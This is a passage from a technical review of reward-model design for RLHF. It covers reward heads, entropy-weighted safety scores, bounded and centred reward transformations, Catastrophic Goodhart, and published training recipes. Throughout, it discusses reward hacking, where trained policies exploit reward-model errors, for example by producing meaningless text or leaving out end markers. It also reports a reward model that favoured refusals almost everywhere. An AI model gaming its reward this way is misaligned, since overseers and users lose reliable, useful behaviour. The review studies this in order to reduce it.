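The weights $\Phi$ are the same for every response. Both $\theta$ and $\Phi$ are random variables, and the network learns the shape and scale of their distributions. A penalty keeps those distributions close to a prior and is meant to keep most factors near zero.

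The sign constraint alone rules out very little. A model that would have given rudeness a negative weight can instead learn a politeness factor and give it a positive one, because training also determines the factors. The score can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. Any benefit therefore probably comes at least as much from the sparsity and randomness as from the signs, and the main comparisons change all three together.

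One of the alternatives was InfoRM, which compresses the hidden state to discard information irrelevant to the preferences. The average accuracies on RewardBench were:

| Base model and number of comparisons | Plain | InfoRM | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 75.7% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 77.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% |

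The non-negative model improves greatly on plain Bradley–Terry, but InfoRM achieves most of the same gains without the sign constraint and does better in the last row. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from 0.49 with the plain model to 0.12 with the non-negative one, which supports the claim that the method reduces the bias towards long answers.

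Duan and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They report that average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose by 12.15 points for one Llama model and 6.57 for another, but averaging the eight scores in the same table gives gains of about 7.5 and 0.2 points. For the second model, four of the five alternative methods scored higher. Nearly all of the first model's gain comes from two benchmarks, on trivia and reading comprehension. Its trivia score rose from 33% to 72%. A policy is unlikely to learn that many facts from 20,000 prompts, so it may mostly have learned to give answers in the expected format.

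The human evaluation is more encouraging but limited. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the first trained policy to the original model 51% of the time, with 18% ties. But the original model had no reward training of this kind, so any improvement might have come from PPO with any decent reward model rather than from the non-negative head. The best-of-N test addresses the constraint more directly. Duan and colleagues report that the plain model showed reward hacking as selection became stronger, while the non-negative model stayed in line with the gold score.

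### Weighting several safety scores

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, constrain the weights more tightly and don't fit them to preferences at all. A large language model rates each response on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and a smaller model with ten output heads learns to predict the ratings. The final reward is a weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and add up to one:

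$$R=\sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau=2.$$

The entropy $H_k$ measures how evenly rule $k$'s ratings are spread over their possible values. A rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets about 1.6 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 1.5.

The reason for this choice is that, among the ten rules, those with higher entropy agreed less often with people's preferences, with correlations of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. Li and colleagues also prove that if the weights start near zero, gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a maximally entropic rule with very little weight. However, the proof assumes that such a rule doesn't rate better responses higher, which does not follow from high entropy. For example, a rule that gives 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one has the highest entropy possible with two values,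 yet it is always right. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy, so it would get the largest weight even though it can't distinguish between responses.

On RewardBench's safety tasks, the method scored 88.5%, against 85.5% for equal weights, 84.2% for random weights and 86.0% for a small network that chose the weights. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one task, on questions that a model should decline to answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, the reported averages were 83.1% for the entropy weights, 77.7% for equal weights and 80.6% for random ones. (The method's own task scores would average about 87% under the benchmark's weighting, so at least one of the printed figures is probably wrong.)

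The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, fitting the ten weights to people's choices with the logistic loss. Li and colleagues tested only accuracy and trained no policy, so it is unknown whether a policy would exploit the rules with the largest weights.

### Frozen and trained features

Experiments take much less compute when the language model is kept frozen, because the developer computes each hidden state once and can then fit many heads to it. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) used this approach in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups in *Rethinking Bradley–Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They fitted small networks and boosted decision trees to frozen embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes for each response. They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so an ordinary classifier that learns whether each response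 was preferred can replace the Bradley–Terry fit. The order is enough for best-of-N selection, but under a KL penalty the size of the reward gaps also matters.

Their study compares different models on top of frozen features, so it doesn't measure what training the features would add. Results from other papers give only a rough idea. In the connectivity experiment described earlier, a linear head on a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 82% on UltraFeedback after 10,000 comparisons. The fully trained 3-billion-parameter models of Hong and colleagues reached about 85% on pairs from the same dataset after 51,200 comparisons. The base models, labels and amounts of data all differ, so the three-point gap can't be attributed to training the features.

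An intermediate option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Duan and colleagues used LoRA to train a plain reward model from Gemma 2B on 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, and it scored 64.5% on RewardBench. Xie and colleagues used the same base model and the same number of comparisons from Unified-Feedback but trained every weight, and their plain model averaged 68.2% over five seeds. The two groups used different training settings, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA. But it is larger than NormBT's overall gain, which is a reason to distrust small differences between methods tested in different papers.

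### What the starting model contributes

The choice of base model can matter more than changing the loss or the head. In the experiments of Duan and colleagues, using ten times as many comparisons raised the plain Gemma 2B reward model's score from 64.5% to 68.2%. Switching to Gemma 2 2B, a newer model of similar size, raised it to 75.7% with the original 40,000 comparisons. Accuracy on familiar data doesn't reveal all the differences between base models. Of the two 3-billion-parameter models that Hong and colleagues tested, Qwen did slightly better on familiar data and on new prompts with answers from familiar models, but Llama did better when the answers came from new models.

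Starting from an existing reward model can also change which mistakes remain. Li and colleagues trained single-score Bradley–Terry models on safety preferences, starting from either an ordinary language model or an existing reward model. The model that started from ordinary Llama 3.1 averaged 66.6% on the safety tasks. It chose the helpful answer to harmless questions that merely sound dangerous only 13.6% of the time, so it had learned to favour refusals almost everywhere. Starting from Skywork's reward model raised those figures to 82.7% and 60.0%. Starting from the FsfairX reward model instead of Llama 3 also raised the average, from 72.4% to 79.3%, but accuracy on questions that a model should decline fell from 86.0% to 46.3%.

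The earlier paper *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compared two kinds of reward model ensembles, which combine the scores of several models. In the first kind, the members shared a pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for reward training. In the second, each member came from a separate pretraining run. Both kinds did better than single reward models, and the second did better than the first. Even the second kind did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members sometimes made the same mistake, which combining their scores could not remove.

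## Experiments on bounding the reward the policy receives

Limiting the reward reduces how much a policy gains from finding a mistake shared by every reward model in an ensemble. Most of the evidence concerns limits applied to the scores of a trained reward model, not limits built into the model before training.

### A limit inside the reward model

A tanh that keeps scores between −1 and 1 caps predicted preferences at $\sigma(2)$, about 88%. A sigmoid, which keeps scores between 0 and 1, lowers the cap to about 73%. In general, scores between $-M$ and $M$ allow predictions up to $\sigma(2M)$.

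The tanh limits the reward gap between the best and worst answers to a prompt to 2, so it can distort even preferences that would fit within that limit on their own. Suppose people choose A over B 95% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. These preferences need gaps of 2.9 and 1.4, a total of 4.3, so the fit has to shrink at least one of them. Without A, the 80% preference would fit easily.

A designer can avoid this by multiplying the score difference by a constant inside the logistic function:

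$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(k\,[R(A)-R(B)]\big).$$

Setting $k=3$ raises the ceiling to 99.75%, which leaves enough room for all three answers, and the policy still receives a reward between −1 and 1. The constant $k$ is the inverse of the temperature discussed in the section on identifiability.

Few experiments have directly tested limits on the reward the policy receives. Hong and colleagues tried a normalised score gap, which did worse than plain Bradley–Terry, but it didn't limit each score separately, so the result is only suggestive.

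### The same order, a different policy

Applying a sigmoid to the scores of a trained reward model doesn't change the model's fit or its ranking of responses, but it can change which policy is best, because choices under uncertainty depend on more than the ranking.

Suppose a user's question is ambiguous. A chatbot can give a safe answer that always scores 2, or it can guess what the user meant, scoring 6 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The guess is equally likely to be right or wrong.

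| Reward the policy receives | Safe answer | Guess, on average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2 | 3 | Guess |
| Score divided by 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Guess |
| Ceiling of 5 | 2 | 2.5 | Guess |
| Ceiling of 3 | 2 | 1.5 | Safe answer |
| Sigmoid | 0.88 | 0.75 | Safe answer |
| Sigmoid after subtracting 6 | 0.02 | 0.25 | Guess |

The sigmoid favours the safe answer because raising the score from 2 to 6 adds only 0.12 to its output, while raising it from 0 to 2 adds 0.38. Subtracting 6 from the scores before applying the sigmoid moves the steep part of the curve to the high scores and reverses the choice.

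Under a KL penalty with $\beta=1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of a response that scores 6 over one that scores 2 by 55 if it receives the raw reward, but by only 1.12 if the reward first passes through a sigmoid. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.029 would restore the factor of 55, but the factor for 2 over 0 would then be about 460,000, compared with 7.4 on the raw reward. No single value of $\beta$ can therefore undo a sigmoid. Subtracting a constant from the reward and dividing by another has the same effect as changing $\beta$.

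### Ceilings, KL penalties and centred sigmoids

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared many such transformations. They argue that the reward should have an upper limit, and that it should grow quickly at first and then level off. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), gives the policy

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big),$$

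where $r$ is the score of the policy's response and $r_{\text{ref}}^{m}$ is the score of one of $M$ responses to the same prompt from the reference model. Each term is the reward model's predicted probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the reference response.

Centring subtracts a reference score, which cancels the arbitrary constant $c(x)$ in each prompt's scores. Without centring, this constant determines where the responses fall on the curve, so one prompt's responses may all lie on the flat top while another's lie on the steep part.

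In the main experiments, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2-2B on the preferred answers in about 33,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. This model was both the starting policy and the reference. They trained a separate copy of Gemma2-2B as the reward model, which ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly, and then trained the policy with PPO. The language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on 256 test prompts.

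The experiments tested whether a limit helps by varying the KL coefficient and capping the reward at fixed values, for example by replacing $r$ with $\min(r, 5)$. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward but improved the win rate. Lowering the cap had a similar effect. Both results suggest that the policy was over-optimizing the learned reward.

The experiments compared curves of different shapes, including sigmoids of varying steepness, a tanh and a polynomial approximation, with and without centring. The centred versions consistently won more often. One variant, $\sigma(3(x-3))$, where $x$ is the centred score, is almost flat at zero, where its slope is nearly 700 times smaller than an ordinary sigmoid's, and rises steeply around 3. With this curve, the policy's win rate was low early in training, and reward hacking appeared later. This supports the argument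 for fast early growth, since the policy starts near $x=0$ and this curve barely rewards improvement until scores are high.

The argument for making the reward level off is that high scores predicted quality less reliably. The reward model's predicted probability that a response would beat the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8 but became less reliable above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 above the reference, so the policy could soon reach scores that were little guide to quality.

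### Win rates with other transformations

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other methods after one pass through the training prompts. Here, AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the length-adjusted percentage of wins against the starting model, and MT-Bench scores answers out of 10.

| Method | What it does | AlpacaEval win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No reward training | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
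| Plain PPO | Raw reward | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardisation | Subtracts running mean, divides by running standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping | Keeps reward within one running standard deviation of running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Min-max | Rescales to [0, 1] by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | Limits high rewards only | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
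| PAR | Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| ODIN | Separates length from quality in the reward model | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| L2 penalty | Regularises the reward model's training | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |

Plain PPO made the model far worse than it was before reward training. When asked to help with slides about chips in aerospace, one policy produced a string of technical words with almost no meaning.

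Clipping failed although a fixed ceiling helped, probably because the clipping window moves. If the policy finds responses that score higher, the running mean rises and the window rises with it, whereas a ceiling of 5 stays at 5. Standardisation adapts in the same way and doesn't limit extreme scores. The L2 penalty also failed, but this doesn't show that constraining the reward model's training is insufficient, because Fu and colleagues tried only a coefficient of 0.005 and a stronger penalty might have worked.

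These comparisons don't cleanly separate the effect of a limit from that of a stronger KL penalty. All the methods used a KL coefficient of 0.005. In the ceiling experiments, a coefficient of 0.01, twice as high, did worse than 0.1. If raw scores have a range of 20, min-max divides them by 20, which changes the objective in the same way as raising the coefficient from 0.005 to 0.1. The sigmoid also weakens the reward relative to the penalty, because its slope is never more than a quarter. Plain PPO might therefore have done much better with a suitable coefficient. A fairer test would tune the coefficient separately for each method.

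When Fu and colleagues extended training to a second pass, the win rates of min-max and WARM fell while PAR's stayed high. A curved limit may therefore help in a way that rescaling doesn't, although this is only one experiment. PAR worked about as well with one reference response as with ten, so centring need not take much extra computation. An uncentred sigmoid did substantially worse than PAR with one reference response.

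### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues also compared PAR with the raw reward on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, using four base models and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2 model's win rate eventually fell to zero with the raw reward, while training with PAR remained stable. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model also collapsed with the raw reward but kept a win rate above 60% with PAR. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved gradually with either reward.

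PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the total reward that will follow each point in a response. Very large rewards cause large prediction errors, which can make the policy's updates erratic. In the experiments, the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR. Fu and colleagues also prove that if every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With their $\gamma$ of 0.999, this limit is a million, which is too loose to tell us much about the actual runs. The theorem also holds for any reward within that range, so it isn't a reason to prefer a sigmoid over other bounded functions.

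GRPO, which has no critic, benefited less. It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. With only two responses, any strictly increasing transformation would give the same values, 1 and −1, ignoring a tiny constant in the division. With the five responses that Fu and colleagues used, the transformation changes the relative spacing of the rewards, but the division removes most of its effect on their overall scale. For Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward and ended near 62% with PAR. For Qwen3, the final win rate was slightly higher with the raw reward, at 84% against 81% with PAR.

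DPO, which needs no separate reward model, reached about 74% on Llama 3.1 under the same judge. PAR also had limited effect on a run's best checkpoint. Its main advantage was that the policy stayed good for longer during training, which made it easier to decide when to stop. Two of the researchers judged 200 answers from one PAR run and preferred the policy's answer 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. This supports using the automated judge, but it doesn't compare PAR with the raw reward.

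### The log-sigmoid transformation

The log-sigmoid method in the table comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They define a response as good if people would prefer it to a reference response, and they want a policy that samples from the reference model's responses given that they are good. Such a policy multiplies each response's original probability by its chance of being good. Since the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies probabilities by $e^{u/\beta}$, the reward with $\beta=1$ should be

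$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Other values of $\beta$ adjust how strongly the policy favours good responses.

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With $\beta=1$, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

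The log-sigmoid separates poor responses much more strongly than PAR does. If one response beats the reference 1% of the time and another 0.1%, the log-sigmoid multiplies the odds of the better one by 10, while PAR multiplies them by about 1.01. The log-sigmoid has an upper bound of zero and no lower bound, so it keeps pushing the policy away from its worst responses but can give the critic very large negative rewards.

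Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, the reference score was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, it came from variations of "I can't answer that". The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every distance from the starting model, according to two separate judges. Policies trained on it also used two known shortcuts less often, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

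The experiments compared the rewards over a range of KL penalties, which makes them stronger evidence for a curved transformation than a comparison at one coefficient. They also tested the transformation's two parts, centring and the log-sigmoid, separately. Centring alone made no difference, as expected, since it only subtracts a constant for each prompt. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw reward.

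The poor result for the log-sigmoid in Fu and colleagues' table conflicts with this. The experiments used different models, data and KL penalties, and the log-sigmoid's lack of a lower bound may have mattered more in Fu and colleagues' runs because the critic was unstable. The log-sigmoid still scored higher on MT-Bench than the starting model, so it didn't fail as plain PPO did.

The transformation also changes how several rewards combine. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being helpful and a 90% chance of being harmless, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their summed raw rewards are equal. Summing the log-sigmoids is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 81% for the first answer and about 45% for the second, so training favours the answer that does well on both.

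### When a KL penalty does not contain errors

A KL penalty penalizes a policy for producing unusual responses, but its size doesn't depend directly on those responses' rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a policy may therefore gain a huge reward with almost no penalty. They write the learned reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. The result depends on whether $X$ is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$.

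Suppose the reference model's chance of producing an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$. Errors above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence from the reference model of about 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million once in every 100,000 responses, it still gains at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. With even larger and rarer errors, the policy can keep this gain while the divergence falls almost to zero. Its other responses hardly change, so its true value stays close to the reference model's. If the chance of an error above $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases, because large errors would be much rarer under the reference model.

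Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, whatever average reward and KL divergence limit are chosen, some policy exceeds that reward while staying below that limit. But if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

Bounding each response's reward prevents a policy from exploiting extreme reward errors to gain a large average reward at a small KL divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy can raise its average reward by at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. At a KL divergence of 0.0003, the gain is at most about 0.012, however extreme the errors were before bounding.

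The limit has to apply to each response's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that averages the rewards first and then passes the average through a sigmoid. A few extreme errors could then raise the average to 10 and the sigmoid to 0.99995, leaving the policy almost nothing to gain from improving its ordinary answers.

Bounding the reward doesn't make it accurate. Even light-tailed errors, if they depend on the true value, can make high scores a poor guide to it. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true value is normally distributed with mean 0, and the reward model makes errors only on responses of middling value. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true value of the selected responses back to 0. Applying a sigmoid to the scores would preserve their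 ranking, so the same responses would be selected.

Heavy tails also don't seem to explain the over-optimisation that researchers usually see. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 Llama responses, and a search for high-scoring sequences found none that would let a policy gain much reward with little KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible responses, so it could have missed worse cases. The errors in these models are probably light-tailed but not independent of true value, a problem that limiting the reward can reduce but not solve.

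Limiting the reward can also introduce an error if some outcomes really are far better or worse than others. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If the designer clips its profits and losses, the agent has no reason to prefer a loss just beyond the clipping point to a ruinous one.

### Saturation and slow learning

A bounded reward can also give the policy too little to learn from. Suppose a policy's responses to a prompt score 5 or 6 with equal probability. An uncentred sigmoid turns these scores into rewards of 0.993 and 0.998, so the policy gains very little by choosing the better response. If the designer first subtracts a reference score of 5.5, the rewards become 0.38 and 0.62.

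Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this effect through reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to the same prompt. They prove a lower bound on the time the policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount, and this bound is proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. In the example, centring makes the variance about 3,400 times larger, so the bound is about 15 times lower. The actual time may change by a larger or smaller factor, because the theorem gives only a lower bound and assumes exact gradients with very small steps.

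A policy can learn slowly even from an accurate reward model, because a model that orders every pair of responses correctly can still give them nearly equal scores. In a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable probability, Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with a very inaccurate one. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some cases, a learned reward with higher variance led to better performance than the true reward.

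Centring answers this objection at the start of training, because the policy and the reference model are then the same and most centred scores are near zero. It becomes less effective as the policy improves. Once most responses score 5 above the reference, the centred sigmoid is as flat as the uncentred one was in the example. A better reference, such as the 85th percentile or a recent version of the policy, would move the steep part of the curve back to the policy's current scores. It would also reward the policy for reaching scores that the reward model may not predict well. How fast a reward should level off therefore depends on where it stops being reliable, and Fu and colleagues leave this question open.

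Under GRPO, the policy gets no learning signal from a group of responses whose rewards are all equal. Clipping can cause this by giving the same reward to every response beyond the limit. Tests of computer code often cause it too, because they give 1 to every program that passes and 0 to every program that fails.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the reward for failed attempts when training agents to fix software. The language model being trained compares its own failed attempts at the same task, with a correct solution available as a guide. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these comparisons into scores. The method then standardises the scores, passes them through a tanh, centres them and limits them to the range from −0.15 to 0.15. Every successful attempt receives 1, so a failed attempt can never score higher than a successful one.

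With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised accuracy from 32.1% to 34.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and from 6.3% to 8.1% on a second benchmark. Random rewards of the same size did not produce these gains, so the variance has to be informative. The reported uncertainty reflects repeated evaluation but not repeated training, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

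### Rewards that add up over many steps

In tasks with many steps, a transformation that preserves the order of single rewards may not preserve the order of their totals. Suppose one trajectory earns 3 and then 0, while another earns 1 twice. The totals are 3 and 2. Applying tanh to each reward changes them to 1.00 and 1.52, which reverses their order.

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, use a transformation of this kind in medicine. For 25,370 intensive-care stays, they had a language model rate the patient's course from 1 to 5 based on the discharge summary. They used these ratings to compare patients, then trained a neural reward model on the comparisons with a penalty on large rewards. For numerical stability, they then clipped each step's reward at the 1st and 99th percentiles and applied $\tanh(r/c)$,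 where $c$ is a constant. A small $c$ makes the tanh flatten rewards well before they reach the clipping point, but if $c$ is large compared with those percentiles, the tanh is nearly linear and it is mainly the clipping that limits rewards.

Patients whose doctors acted more like the resulting policy had more days without organ support and recovered from shock sooner. Agreement with this policy was associated with mortality about as strongly as agreement with a policy trained on survival alone. The pattern also held in 4,404 patients from a hospital in Amsterdam, although the effects were smaller. These are associations in past records, and sicker patients may differ in ways the analysis didn't adjust for. The main comparisons also varied the source of the reward, so they don't show whether the clipping and tanh helped.

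Tan and colleagues note that the tanh preserves relative ordering. This holds for single-step rewards, apart from ties created by clipping, but the fit used totals over as many as 18 four-hour steps, and the order of those totals can change. A designer can check for reversals by adding up the transformed rewards and counting how many of the original comparisons the new totals still order correctly.

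## Published training recipes and code

A published recipe shows which settings a developer used, but not whether those settings caused the good results, because developers change many things at once and often copy a setting from an earlier paper without testing it. The few cases in which someone changed only one setting are better evidence.

### Normalising rewards in control tasks

Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 in the simulated robotics tasks and 0.05 in the Atari games. They considered the scale arbitrary because the reward model only compares sums of rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the comparisons contain some information about scale, which the normalization discards.

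They chose a standard deviation of 0.05 for the learned reward so that they could keep the training settings they used with the games' real scores. One of these settings was an entropy bonus of 0.01, a small reward for keeping the policy's actions varied. With a standard deviation of 1, the bonus would have had to be 0.2 to keep the same balance between it and the learned reward.

They also normalised the scores of each of the three networks in their ensemble before averaging them. Otherwise, a network with scores ten times larger than the others' would have determined most of the rankings.

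Setting the mean reward to zero can change the best policy when episodes differ in length, as in the lander example. Christiano and colleagues had already removed all variable-length episodes and used penalties instead, because ending an episode when the robot falls over gives the policy a hint about the goal.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tests six changes to its method, such as using one network instead of an ensemble and dropping the L2 penalty, but it doesn't test training without normalisation. In the Atari games, the reward model trained for 200 epochs before the policy started learning, to reduce the risk that an untrained reward model would teach the policy something it could not unlearn.

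Bewley and colleagues made all the rewards negative in their landing task and positive in their two fixed-length tasks. The sign doesn't affect the best policy in the fixed-length tasks, but they found the trees easier to read with positive rewards. They describe this as purely anecdotal.

*PEBBLE* (2021) is a method for learning control tasks from comparisons, in which the reward changes during training. The policy learns from a store of past steps, so the algorithm recomputes the reward of every stored step whenever it refits the reward model. Otherwise, the policy would learn from a mixture of old and new rewards that might have different scales.

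### The reward head in OpenAI's summarisation work

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, and later recipes follow many of their choices. To build the reward model, they took a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, added a reward head with random weights and trained it for one pass over human comparisons of summaries.

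*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) draws the starting weights of the reward model's head from $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$, where $d$ is the size of the hidden state. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline with open models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024). They call the formula a minor typo because the original code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. The two probably agree, with the formula giving the variance and the code giving the standard deviation.

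When the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the variance is 1/4,097 and the standard deviation is about 1/64, which gave a typical starting gap of 1 in the earlier example. A developer copying the recipe could easily use 1/4,097 as the standard deviation by mistake. The starting gaps would then be about 0.016, and the first gradients reaching the layers below the head would be 64 times smaller. That isn't necessarily worse, but it differs from the published recipe.

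Stiennon and colleagues trained between three and ten reward models with different random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data, because the order of the data and the reward head's starting weights both affected the results. A single run with the same settings may therefore do worse than the published model.

### Choosing the zero point

After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT, using demonstrations written by its labellers. The stated reason is that the loss ignores shifts in the reward, which leaves the developer free to choose any zero point but doesn't explain why this one is best.

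Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes, with four seeds for each size. Their validation results, presumably from before the shift, show that the comparisons do little to determine the constant. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Mean score | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8 ± 0.2% | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 1.66 ± 0.09 |
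| 2.8 billion | 66.9 ± 0.3% | 0.9 ± 2.4 | 1.36 ± 0.21 |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9 ± 0.4% | 4.8 ± 1.5 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |

Runs of the same size had almost the same accuracy and a fairly similar spread of scores, but their average scores differed by whole points.

Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, but it matters once the recipe gives some responses a fixed score. The reward head produces a number at every token, and training uses only the one at the marker that ends the summary. A summary without this marker has no valid score, so the recipe gives it −1. (Huang and colleagues suspect, based on an earlier project, that OpenAI did this too.) This is a heavy penalty if finished summaries average 4.8, but if they average −3, it rewards the policy for leaving out the marker.

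Centring the rewards on the reference summaries puts the score for an unfinished summary, −1, a little below the average score for a human summary. That score may still be too high for a policy that starts out much worse than the human writers. In two examples from Huang and colleagues, the largest reward model gives the fine-tuned model's summaries −3.4 and −4.0, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher. But those summaries came from a 1-billion-parameter model that had its own reward model, and the trained policies did learn to finish their summaries.

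### Turning one setting on and off

Huang and colleagues tested one scaling step by itself. Reward whitening rescales the rewards in each small batch during policy training. If $m$ is their mean and $s$ their standard deviation, the new reward is

$$r' = \frac{r-m}{s} + m.$$

With whitening, the policies wrote shorter summaries, which the GPT-3.5 judge preferred less often. Among summaries of similar length, the policies did about equally well with and without whitening, so whitening seems to have changed the length of the summaries more than their quality.

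The formula suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a summary has 30 tokens, the last token gets a reward of 4.5, and the others get zero (ignoring the KL penalty). The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.81, so whitening changes each zero to about −0.04. Each extra token then slightly lowers the total reward, much as a constant reward per step affected the lander. With a final reward of 8, each zero would become about +0.08, which favours longer summaries. Whitening can therefore favour shorter or longer summaries, depending on the scores. Huang and colleagues did not test whether this explains their result.

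The same recipe didn't produce a good policy with every seed. Two of the 1-billion-parameter policies moved a long way from the starting model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85. At the recipe's $\beta$ of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts about 2.5 and 4.25 points from their rewards. The reward model's scores on validation data ranged from about −5.5 to 8.3, so the policies could raise their scores by more than the penalty. Both did well on the training objective, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

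Huang and colleagues also compared the reward head with DPO, which has no head and takes its implicit reward from how much the policy changes each response's probability. They trained both on the same data in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate on validation comparisons at all three sizes. They suggest one possible explanation, that a linear head can easily produce large changes in reward, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. The head's weights need not grow to produce these changes, since Hong and colleagues found that most of the change was in the hidden states.

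### More recent reward models

Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes one pass over the data as the most common practice. Its example code uses PyTorch's standard linear layer for the reward head and doesn't set the starting weights, so PyTorch draws them uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{d}$. Nothing in the code bounds the score. The layer's constant term cancels in every comparison, so it never receives a gradient and keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it or the developer sets it afterwards.

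Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested the effect of the starting model more directly in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They collected both ratings and comparisons for the same responses. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, then trained Bradley–Terry models starting from either this rating model or the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama.

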